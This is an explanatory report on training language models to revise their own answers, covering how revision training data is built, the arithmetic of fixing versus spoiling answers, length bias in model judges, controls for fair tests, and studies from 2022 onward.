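# Training language models to revise their own answers

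## What it means to train a model to revise its answers

Revision training is further training that makes a language model better at improving answers it has already written. It rests on the hypothesis that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenge this idea in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asking why a model that can produce the right answer on a second try did not do so on the first. Evaluating a revision method therefore means finding out whether the final answers get better, and whether the gain comes from revising or from training that has improved the first answer.

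A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually came next. After this training, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model at this stage that completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with fragments of unrelated web pages.

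Two kinds of further training matter here. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example texts, such as questions with good answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. The reward may come from a program that checks a sum or from a second model trained on human preferences.

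The examples for supervised fine-tuning often come from a stronger model, called the teacher. The model trained on them is the learner. Much of the literature calls this arrangement distillation.

### The training record

Suppose the question is what twelve pens cost when three pens cost £2. The draft, or first answer, multiplies twelve by two and gives £24. The feedback, text about what is wrong with an answer, is that £2 buys three pens, not one. A request to revise follows, and then the revision, which is a new answer written with the draft in view. It counts four groups of three pens and gives £8. Together these pieces make one training record.

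Feedback is optional, and the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls revision without it "direct refinement". The request to revise can also be entirely general. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) warn the model that its solution might contain an error and ask it to "correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution". This wording allows for a correct draft, so the model may have to repeat its original answer.

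A record of this kind contains a bad answer, and it matters a good deal which parts the model learns to write. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the target text. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes the loss for conversations as a sum over tokens with a switch on each one. In slightly simplified notation:

loss = − Σ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | all earlier tokens)

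Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and mⱼ is 1 if the model should learn to write that token and 0 if the token only supplies context. Developers normally set mⱼ to 0 for everything the user wrote. In conversations with several exchanges, Lambert says it is common to count either only the model's final reply or every reply toward the loss. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one variant of a model trained on every reply and another trained only on final replies. For the second variant, each long conversation is split into as many as five examples so that earlier replies can also be used as final replies.

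In ordinary conversations, it matters little which replies the loss covers, because all of them are good. A revision record, however, includes a flawed draft. If the loss covers every reply, the model learns to write the draft's £24 as well as the revision's £8, and its first answers may get worse. Splitting the record into one example per reply causes the same problem, because the draft becomes the target of its own example. The safe approach is to use the draft only as context and train on the revision, plus the feedback if the model will later have to write its own.

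### Outside information and intrinsic self-correction

When someone uses the trained model, the feedback may include information the model did not have when it wrote the draft. A program can run the model's code and return the error message, a search engine can return a relevant page, and a person can point out the mistake. Even the word "wrong" is outside information, because it indicates that the draft needs to change.

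Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for revision in which the model has only the question, its draft and its own feedback. This definition depends on what is available when the model is used. Kumar and colleagues let a program compare answers with the correct ones during training but withhold it at test time, and they count the result as intrinsic. Kamoi and colleagues instead group fine-tuning with tools and search engines as a source of external information, because the training data added something the original model lacked. This report follows Huang and colleagues' definition.

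Outside information can make a model's answers worse as well as better. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then solve them again after seeing the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

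### When revising pays

Counts like Reitich's follow from a piece of bookkeeping that holds for any revision method, provided that the same questions and the same marking rule apply before and after. Call the fraction of all questions with a wrong draft and a right revision the share fixed, and the fraction with a right draft and a wrong revision the share broken. Then

accuracy after revision = accuracy before + share fixed − share broken

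This is an identity, true by counting. Questions that were right and stayed right, or were wrong and stayed wrong, change nothing.

The shares depend on how many right and wrong drafts there were to begin with, so it helps to separate that out. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the chance that a revision fixes a wrong draft, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. A fraction 1 − a of the drafts is wrong, so the share fixed is (1 − a)·f. The share broken is a·b. Revising pays when

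(1 − a)·f > a·b

or, put differently, when f is more than a/(1 − a) times as large as b.

A hypothetical model with a = 0.8, f = 0.2 and b = 0.05 is four times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to spoil a right one, yet revising gains it nothing. Out of 100 questions, it fixes 4 of its 20 wrong drafts and spoils 4 of its 80 right ones. With the same f and b, a model that started at 60% accuracy would gain 5 points, and one that started at 95% would lose 3.75. Reitich notes that the multiplier a/(1 − a) rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%, where even fixing every wrong draft can't make up for spoiling more than one in nineteen right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, derives the same formula and calls this the base-rate effect.

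Asking for more rounds does not solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two chances stay the same in every round and the model sees only its latest answer, the probability of a right answer to a single question approaches f/(f + b), wherever it started. If every question has the invented model's chances, that level is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. A model that began at 60% would go to 65%, then 68.75%, and keep rising towards 80%, while one that began at 95% would fall towards 80%.

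Training that raises a but leaves f and b unchanged makes revising less worthwhile, even though the final answers improve. In practice f would probably fall too, because the questions a better model still gets wrong are likely to be the harder ones.

Accuracy before and after revision also doesn't show how many answers the model fixed and how many it spoiled. If the number of right answers out of 100 falls from 90 to 88, the model may have fixed nothing and spoiled two right answers, or fixed all ten wrong answers and spoiled twelve right ones. Only a question-by-question record can distinguish these cases, and even that depends on how the answers are marked. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that some apparent corrections only change the format. If the marking program looks for a numeral, it will mark a draft ending in "eight pounds" wrong and a revision ending in "8" right, though the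 answer is the same.

With this bookkeeping, we can separate three things that training may improve: the first answer, the text of the revision, and the decision whether to revise. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 questions.

| | Right in draft | Fixed | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 80 | 80 | 600 |
| Training improved the first answer | 680 | 70 | 70 | 680 |
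| Training improved the revisions | 600 | 160 | 80 | 680 |
| Training improved the decision | 600 | 80 | 0 | 680 |

Every trained model ends at 68%. In the first, revising contributes nothing, so a user could skip it and save the computation. The last has stopped changing answers that were right, but it may write no better corrections than the untrained model did.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) similarly separates the last two abilities, calling them confidence (keeping right answers) and critique (fixing wrong ones). Zhang treats the choice between the draft and the revision as a separate policy, which can be to always keep the draft, always accept the revision, or use a gate, a small separate program that looks at the draft and chooses. Zhang also distinguishes spotting a doubtful draft from predicting that a revision will help, since a doubtful answer may stay wrong after another try.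 Without a gate, the model makes the choice as it revises, by repeating its answer or changing it.

### Scoring answers that are not simply right or wrong

A summary or a piece of advice has no answer key, so researchers ask people to rate the answers or to say which of two they prefer. Increasingly they use another language model as the judge, mainly because it is cheaper, and report a win rate, the fraction of comparisons that one side wins. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, and a model's less than a cent. He describes human data as noisy but low in bias and model data as less noisy but more biased, so a model judge's errors tend to lean in the same direction.

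A judge's preference for longer text is the error that matters most for revision. Revisions often keep the draft's content and add to it, so such a judge will favor them whether or not they are better.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied why LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, using GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. When the prompt asked for rich, relevant and logical detail, GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to about 70% on a set of 805 instructions. Length alone didn't help, since an answer pasted three times over lost to the original, as did one padded with loosely related detail. The researchers concluded that longer answers win because they carry more information, which the judge rewards. Whether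 that is a bias depends on what the reader needed, since someone who asked a short question may not want a long answer.

Evidence on whether newer judges prefer longer answers is mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs in which one answer expanded the other to nearly three times its length, and a fair judge should have declared a tie. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter) to +1 (always prefers the longer), Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content.

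In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in 2026, and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). Llama 3.3 is in both studies, so newer models alone can hardly explain the different results. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions on pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, which differ in many ways besides length, while Soumik's pairs differ mainly in length. A draft and its expanded revision are more like Soumik's pairs, so length bias remains a risk for revision studies, at least with some judges.

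Human raters can also favor longer answers. Lambert observes that such answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who are rating quickly. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, measured a preference for longer responses of 12.9% among people and 17.3% among model judges. A study can reduce this bias by comparing answers of similar length, as Hu and colleagues propose, or by statistically correcting the win rate for length. At the least, it should report how much longer the revisions were.

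### What a fair test needs

Suppose a model answers 60% of test questions correctly before revision training, and 70% afterwards when scored on its revised answers. The ten-point gain could have several causes other than revision, and a fair test needs a control for each.

The learner may have improved only because it saw more questions with good answers. The control is a second learner that trains on the same questions and final answers, without the drafts and feedback. If it also reaches 70% in one attempt, the revision format added nothing. Kamoi and colleagues require a version of this control, saying that anyone who fine-tunes a model to revise should also fine-tune the model that writes the first answers, as far as possible.

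Revision also takes extra computation, since a draft, a piece of feedback and a revision require three calls to the model. The same three calls could instead produce three independent answers, with a majority vote to choose among them, a method known as self-consistency. Where answers are too varied for a vote, a judge can pick the best. Huang and colleagues ask that any new revision method be compared with such alternatives using equal computation. The amount of computation may still differ when the number of calls is the same, because a revision call has to read the draft and the feedback as well as the question.

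The prompt for the first answer also needs to include the full instructions. For example, a task might require a product description that covers five features, but the first prompt is only "describe this product", and the request to revise is "make sure all five features appear". The revision will score higher, but so would a first draft written with the full instructions. Kamoi and colleagues accept weak drafts in a study that only tests whether the final answers beat those of other methods, but not as support for a claim that a model can improve on its best first attempt.

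Finally, the test must not reveal when to stop revising. Some experiments have checked each draft against the correct answer and asked for a revision only if the draft was wrong. That sets b to zero by design, so accuracy cannot fall. The invented model from earlier, whose gain was exactly zero, would appear to improve from 80% to 84%. On questions with four options, even a program that replaced each wrong choice with one of the other three at random would raise accuracy from 80% to almost 87%. Training can use the correct answers, but a test that uses them to decide when to revise measures an accuracy no user could get, since, as Huang and colleagues remark, anyone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask the model.

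## 2022: Training on answers rewritten after feedback

In 2022, developers who trained models on human feedback mostly collected it by showing people two answers and recording which they preferred. Such a comparison carries very little information and leaves out what was wrong with the rejected answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people instead write down what is wrong with an answer, and that a language model use the comment to write a better answer to train on.

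They tried this on summaries of posts from Reddit, a discussion site. The drafts came from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's model GPT-3 that the company had trained to follow instructions. The method has five steps:

1. InstructGPT writes a draft summary of a post.
2. A person reads the post and the draft and writes feedback.
3. InstructGPT gets the post, the draft and the feedback, and writes 20 revisions.
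4. A program picks the revision closest in meaning to the feedback. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies near the lists of texts with similar meanings, and compares the lists.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to write the chosen revision when given only the post.

The fourth step assumes that feedback describes what a better summary would contain. In one case where it did, the draft asked only whether the author should ask her boyfriend if he had lied about visiting an old flame. The feedback pointed out that the visit came early in the relationship, that he had already denied it when they were drunk, and that he had lied before, and the chosen revision included all three points.

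By the fifth step, the draft and the feedback are no longer used. The fine-tuned model reads a post and writes one summary, and its training never involved improving a draft.

### Which models could follow feedback

The method fails if the model doesn't use the feedback, so Scheurer and colleagues first tested this on a task with a known right answer. A program built sentences containing up to ten offensive words, and the feedback named up to three of them to remove. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. The model sizes below are given in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The sizes of the smaller models are third-party estimates.

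| | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

The researchers concluded that only the largest models made more than negligible use of feedback, and from then on they experimented only with those models. Even these failed more than 60% of the time at a task that a few lines of code could do. Training models to follow instructions made little difference. The size threshold applies to the models of that time and is weak evidence of how large a model has to be today.

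### Did the summaries get better?

After fine-tuning with feedback on just 100 posts, GPT-3 wrote summaries that an evaluator preferred to the Reddit users' own summaries 51% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-3 without fine-tuning and 35% for InstructGPT. A copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's unrevised drafts reached 44%. So imitating InstructGPT accounts for 25 of the 32 points that GPT-3 gained, and the revisions account for the other 7.

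That 7-point difference is uncertain because each figure has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 4 or 5 points. In a direct comparison, the model trained on revisions beat the one trained on drafts 57% of the time, also with a standard error of about 5 points. Two of the authors wrote the feedback, and one author did the judging.

In a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired 31 annotators, gathered feedback on 5,000 posts and tested on 698. They named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback. The annotators also wrote their own summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. Win rates against these stronger summaries are lower and can't be compared with the earlier win rates.

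| What produced the summary | Win rate against annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on drafts | 27.3% |
| InstructGPT, which wrote the drafts | 22.5% |

Training on revisions beat training on drafts by only 4 points, with a standard error of 1.7 on each figure. With 100 posts, the size of the first study, the two kinds of training tied at 19.6%, below InstructGPT itself, so the earlier result did not hold up. The researchers suspect the feedback was part of the reason. In 2022 they had written it themselves, under instructions to mention how the summary could improve, while the hired annotators wrote more varied comments.

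The variety also made the fourth step ineffective, as picking the revision most similar to the feedback now did no better than picking at random. The researchers switched to asking InstructGPT whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and the revision it rated highest beat a random one 56% of the time. The longest revision did so 65% of the time. Longer revisions may well have been better, since 77% of the feedback concerned missing content, but the result could also mean that the evaluators just liked longer summaries.

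Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's revision to the original draft 59.4% of the time when the model had only been asked for a better summary, and 63.9% of the time when it had also received feedback. Picking the best of five revisions made with feedback raised the figure to 69.1%. If 50% means no change, a single revision without feedback achieved about two thirds of the gain of one with feedback. But feedback did raise the share of revisions that fixed the annotator's main complaint, from 30.8% to 49.6%.

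The 2022 paper also found that feedback helped most when the draft was poor. When evaluators ranked the draft fourth out of five summaries, a revision with feedback beat it 83% of the time, but when they ranked it second, only 7.8%. Much of this gap follows from the ranking itself. A randomly chosen competitor would beat a fourth-place draft 75% of the time and a second-place draft 25% of the time, because three of the other four summaries rank above the first and only one ranks above the second. The revisions did somewhat better than this against fourth-place drafts and worse against second-place drafts, so a smaller effect remains, and revising may make a good draft worse.

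Writing feedback took annotators nearly as long as writing a complete summary, about 183 seconds compared with 196. Training on the revisions worked at least as well as training on the annotators' summaries, even though evaluators liked the annotators' summaries much better. The researchers think GPT-3 learned more from the revisions because they were closer to what a language model would write, and GPT-3 did assign them higher probability. In a second round of judging, however, the two kinds of training scored almost the same, at 36.0% and 35.4%.

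The study's best result, a win rate of 50.8%, combined training on revisions with a selection step. The researchers trained a separate model on people's preferences, had the fine-tuned GPT-3 write 64 summaries of each post, and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. The same selection gave 45.1% when applied to summaries from InstructGPT, without any training on revisions, so most of the progress toward human level came from choosing among many first answers.

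### A model that writes its own feedback

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on the steps that Scheurer and colleagues had discarded. They mainly wanted to help people check a model's work, and people who saw the model's feedback found about 50% more flaws in summaries. The model also learned to revise answers.

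The task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Paid labelers read several model-written answers to each question, wrote feedback on each flaw, and rewrote the answer to fix it. In one example, the draft placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the feedback was that the setting was a video game, and the revision placed the kingdom in Minecraft. If an answer had several flaws, labelers wrote a series of revisions, each building on the last. When an answer was too poor to repair, they marked it for a complete rewrite, so the revision data left out the worst drafts.

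A single model then learned all the tasks together: answering the question, judging whether an answer had flaws, writing feedback, judging whether feedback was helpful, and revising. The researchers removed the feedback from half of the revision examples so that the model also learned to improve an answer directly. They computed the loss only on the text or label the person had supplied for each task, so a model's flawed draft served only as context.

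Larger models wrote more helpful feedback on their own answers, even though flaws in those answers were harder to find. They also improved on their drafts when they revised, while smaller models barely did. In these tests, the model scored its draft and its revision for flaws and could keep the draft. When the researchers removed that choice, the small models' revisions were much worse than their drafts. Deciding when to revise, as discussed in the previous section, had kept the small models from replacing their drafts with worse answers.

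Revisions based on a single piece of the model's own feedback did not clearly beat revisions made without feedback. They did better when the model wrote several pieces of feedback and used the one it rated most helpful, but this took extra computation. With a similar amount of computation, writing eight fresh answers and keeping the best worked about as well, and writing eight revisions without feedback and keeping the best worked possibly better. Saunders and colleagues describe these results as somewhat noisy and conclude that using feedback may not be competitive at equal computation.

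The feedback may have added so little because, on the summarization task, the models were better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at describing the flaw. This gap did not shrink as the models grew. A model that finds a problem can sometimes fix it directly, and a written comment that misses the problem won't help. OpenAI continued to work on improving the written comments. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models that criticize code. People preferred the models' feedback to human feedback in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error.

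### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a way to train a model without human feedback on individual harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. They gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and 140,335 by a model.

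In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app for it. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy. After a second instruction, to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against the idea and mentions possible legal trouble. The researchers replaced the draft with the revision and repeated the cycle, for a total of four revisions per prompt. Each time, they drew a pair of instructions at random from a set of 16, which was the "constitution" for this stage. Some pairs were general, and others dealt with a particular concern such as sexism or suitability for children. The prompts also included worked examples, because the model sometimes wrote feedback when it should have written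 a revision.

Bai and colleagues measured the effect with a preference model trained on people's comparisons. Scores for harmlessness rose with each of the four revisions, and scores for helpfulness fell. They warn that the preference model is less reliable at high scores. They judged from reading samples that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones made only minor improvements.

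One example, a question about shoplifting, shows how later rounds can change a good answer. The first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. In its second-round feedback, the model called this answer perfect, but the procedure had no way to stop there, so the model had to rewrite it anyway and made a few small changes. In the fourth round, the model wrote that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and its next revision no longer mentioned that stealing is against the law.

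Feedback again had a limited effect. Writing it before revising made small models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models. The large model's feedback was often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually less harmful than the drafts. The improvement probably came mostly from the instruction to rewrite, which already named the kinds of content to remove. Bai and colleagues kept the feedback step partly because it may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

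They then took a model trained only to predict text and fine-tuned it on the prompts paired with the revisions from all four rounds. To keep it helpful, they mixed in about 270,000 ordinary answers from the helpful model. People who chatted with the resulting model found it less harmful than the helpful model that wrote the drafts, but also less helpful. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues meant it as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which made it considerably less harmful.

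### Training on the result or on the process

The fine-tuned Anthropic model gives its safer answer at the first attempt. It writes no feedback and no revision when someone uses it, because its training examples contained neither a draft nor a comment. The same goes for the main method of Scheurer and colleagues. Both train on the result of revising:

make log p(revision | question) larger

Saunders and colleagues also trained on the process. When one model has to write both the feedback and the revision, the goal is

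make log p(feedback, revision | question, draft) larger

Training on the rewritten answers mainly raises the accuracy of the model's first answer, *a* in the previous section. It gives the model no practice at reading a draft, so any improvement at revising would be a side effect. Training on the process of revising aims to make the model more likely to fix a wrong draft and less likely to spoil a right one, but it helps only if the model is run for the extra revision steps, whereas a model trained on the rewritten answers needs a single call.

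A project can train one model to revise answers, then use the revisions to train another model to write better first attempts. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), people wrote feedback on programs that had failed their tests, and a model trained to apply feedback rewrote the programs. The researchers kept the rewritten programs that passed and fine-tuned the original model on those.

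Scheurer and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a side experiment of the 2023 study. They used the same 5,000 posts to train one copy of GPT-3 to write the revision from the post alone, and another to write the feedback and then the revision from the post and a draft. The first copy won 36.0% of comparisons with the annotators' summaries, while the second, starting from InstructGPT's drafts, won 26.1%.

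It is doubtful that the second model improved its drafts at all. The drafts were not judged in this round, but they scored 22.5% in the earlier one. Two other methods scored 5 to 6 points higher in this round than in the earlier one, and if the drafts had gained as much, they would have scored roughly 28%. The researchers point out that writing both feedback and a revision is harder than writing a revision alone, and that they had not tuned the training settings for the harder task. This was a single experiment on a model from 2020. Still, the same revisions were more useful as examples of good first answers than as examples of how to revise. Researchers returned to this idea in 2026, when they trained models to give their revised answers on the first try.

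## From 2022: Learning the changes that turn a bad answer into a good one

Some researchers kept the bad answer in the training data and tried to teach models how to turn it into a better one. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) broke each change into small edits and trained a model to write those edits before the better answer.

The aim was to bring answers into line with human values. Each record contains a situation or question, called the context, followed by a bad answer (the source), a chain of edits, and a good answer (the target). The chain of edits lists the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the source into the target. In one record, Kevin wants to see a movie with a friend. In the source he smuggles snacks into the theater in his bag, and in the target he buys them at the concession stand.

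### Finding the cheapest chain

Nobody had recorded the edits, so a program had to infer them. There are endless ways to turn one sentence into another, including deleting everything and starting again. The program therefore assigns each edit a penalty and looks for the sequence with the lowest total. It uses dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of a problem first and builds the full solution from the stored results.

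Suppose the source is "keep the wallet", the target is "return the lost wallet", each word is one token and every operation costs 1. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i words of the source into the first j words of the target. Then D(i, j) is the smallest of:

- D(i − 1, j) + the cost of a deletion
- D(i, j − 1) + the cost of an insertion
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + the cost of a replacement, or + 0 if the two words are the same

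The program fills in a table from the top left.

| | (nothing) | return | the | lost | wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| keep | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| the | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| wallet | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the number of edits needed, which is 2. To recover those edits, the program walks back from that cell and notes which option produced each number. "Wallet" matched "wallet", "lost" was inserted, "the" matched "the", and "return" replaced "keep". The chain is therefore to replace "keep" with "return" and then insert "lost".

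Liu and colleagues ran the program with five different sets of costs, so that one pair of answers could yield several chains and therefore several training records. A higher insertion cost, for example, discourages chains that add words. Some of the settings add less variety than they seem to. With costs listed in the order insertion, deletion, replacement, the setting (1, 1, 2) gives a cost of 2 both for replacing "keep" with "return" and for deleting "keep" and inserting "return". Under (1, 2, 3), both routes cost 3. For a single swapped word, the two routes therefore tie under either setting, and the order in which the code checks the options decides the result. Apart from the order of the steps, a one-word swap has only two sensible chains, whatever the settings.

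The program then puts the chain into words, joining neighboring edits. One chain for a question about putting out a fire deletes "choose" and replaces "to extinguish it with my hand" with "will run and call for help". In the finished record, the context and source come first, then a marker, then the chain and the target. The researchers fine-tuned the model to minimize

loss = − Σ log p(tⱼ | context, source, earlier tokens of the chain and target)

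where the sum runs over the tokens of the chain and the target. The bad answer serves only as context. The chain does quote pieces of it, but as words to remove.

A complete chain already contains every new word of the target, so after writing it the model mostly just has to assemble the answer. The researchers saw this as an advantage because a person can step in halfway. In the example of Kevin's snacks, the trained model proposed that he ask his friend to bring him one, which raters scored 2.19 out of 7 for alignment with human values. A person changed the edit so that Kevin asks his friend to eat a snack later. The model completed the chain from there, and the new answer scored 4.27. However, the improvement came from information the person supplied after the model's own edits had failed.

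### The reinforcement stage

A model fine-tuned on edits tended to give acceptable but generic answers. In one test, the source text had Jerry call his new school friends pigs because they eat lunch together, and the model's revision had him tell them that his favorite ice cream is chocolate. The revision is inoffensive but doesn't address the situation.

So the researchers added reinforcement learning, mainly to make the answers fit the context. They built negative examples by pairing a context and source with a good answer from another context, so the chains led to an acceptable but irrelevant target. They tried two ways of using these examples.

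In adversarial imitation, they train a second model on the negative examples alone. The main model then learns to favor tokens that the second model finds unlikely. In simplified notation, training makes this quantity larger:

α · log p_new(token) − log p_negative(token) − β · drift

Here p_new is the probability under the model being trained, p_negative is the probability under the second model, and drift measures how far the new probabilities are from those of the fine-tuned model. The researchers choose the weights α and β. Without the last term, the model could produce text that scores well but reads badly.

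Value modeling uses a classifier instead. The researchers train it to tell positive examples from negative ones, turn its output into a reward r, and make this quantity larger:

r · p_new(token) / p_old(token) − β · drift

The fine-tuned model, whose probabilities are p_old, writes the sample answers. The model in training would assign them different probabilities, and the ratio corrects for this difference.

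### What the raters preferred

The learner was GPT-2 medium, a model with roughly 350 million parameters, and its main competitors were GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Liu and colleagues recruited 297 people in the United States through an online panel, 99 for each of three datasets. The raters scored answers on seven-point scales without knowing which model had written them. On Moral Stories, a dataset of short narratives, *Second Thoughts are Best* gives these average scores for alignment:

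| System | Alignment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, edits alone | 3.80 |
| InstructGPT | 4.20 |
| GPT-2, edits and value modeling | 4.85 |

Learning the edits was not enough to beat InstructGPT. The final model led by 0.65 points, and 1.05 points of its score came from the reinforcement stage. That stage was meant to improve coherence, which may also have raised the moral ratings, since people may hesitate to call an answer moral if it ignores the situation.

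The comparison also gives GPT-2 an advantage. It had trained on examples from the same dataset, while InstructGPT received only a one-line request to make the sentence align with morality. The researchers kept such prompts simple to imitate ordinary users. On three collections of movie and internet dialogue, edits alone did beat InstructGPT. The scores on movie dialogue were 14.00 and 11.47, and value modeling raised the first to 17.35. But these scores measure word overlap with the dataset's reference answers, which favors a model that has learned the dataset's wording in training.

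To isolate the value of the edits, the researchers compared models trained with them to models trained directly on the same source and target pairs. They trained both kinds of model on one of the main datasets, then transferred them to two smaller ones with few examples to learn from. One of these was TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The models trained with edits transferred better, so the intermediate steps seem to help when human-labeled data are scarce. Adding more chains of edits for the same pairs did not consistently improve the results, perhaps partly because different edit costs so often produce much the same chain.

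### Answers the model never wrote

"Second thoughts" implies first thoughts, but GPT-2 had not written any of the bad answers. They came from the datasets.

The replies in *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) come from three other chatbots, BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, which answered questions from Reddit. For *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), paid workers wrote both the moral and the immoral action. The third dataset, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), supplied requests with good and bad excuses for refusing them. A model trained on these pairs practices on mistakes made by people and other models, which may differ from its own.

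The good answers were hardly revisions either. Ziems and colleagues asked their workers to write their own answer to the question, in line with a moral rule they had just stated. Emelin and colleagues asked for two different ways of reaching the same goal, and the paired actions had little in common. On a scale where 0 apparently means identical, the most similar pairs, which were set aside for testing, had an average distance of 0.46, and the training pairs averaged 0.85. The paired excuses also have little in common. For example, when asked to brush their teeth before bed, one person objects to minty toothpaste, while in the good version the person has just finished brushing. The minimal sequence of edits between such answers describes how their wording differs and doesn't record what anyone would do to repair the first one.

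The test also used only bad answers as sources, so the model never had to recognize a good answer and leave it alone. The ratings therefore give some evidence of how likely it is to fix a bad draft, but not of how likely it is to spoil a good one. Liu's next method, Stable Alignment, replaced these ready-made datasets with simulated discussions between language models.

### A corrector trained on samples from the generator

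Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, took the bad answers from the model that needed correcting. They used two models. The generator writes the draft and stays as it is. The corrector reads the question and the draft and writes a complete revision. Training runs in a loop:

1. The generator writes several answers to each question, and a scoring program rates them. In the math experiments each answer is a short computer program, which scores 1 if it produces the right number and 0 otherwise.
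2. The researchers pair answers to the same question in which one scores higher than the other.
3. The corrector trains on these pairs, with the worse answer as context and the better one as the target.
4. The corrector revises answers from the pool. The scoring program rates the revisions, they join the pool, and the loop returns to the second step.

The loss on each pair is −log p(better answer | question, worse answer). Some pairs enter training more often than others:

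chance of choosing a pair ∝ exp(α · gain in score + β · similarity)

A larger β favors better answers that stay close to the worse one. The corrector gets no list of edits, so this preference is what encourages it to keep the correct parts of a draft. In one math problem, the draft program calculated how long someone spends grooming two dogs over 30 days but gave the answer in minutes instead of hours. The corrector copied the program and added a division by 60.

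The generator and corrector were both versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. Welleck and colleagues reported accuracy when the corrector revised every draft and when it revised only the wrong ones, which a real user couldn't do without knowing which drafts were wrong. Because both models always chose their most likely output and each draft got one revision, the gap between the two figures is the share of drafts broken, meaning changed from right to wrong. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

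| Test | Draft | Every draft revised | Only wrong drafts revised | Chance of fixing a wrong draft | Chance of spoiling a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98% | 1% |
| Four arithmetic sets | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 57% | 10% |
| GSM8K | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% | 17% | 35% |

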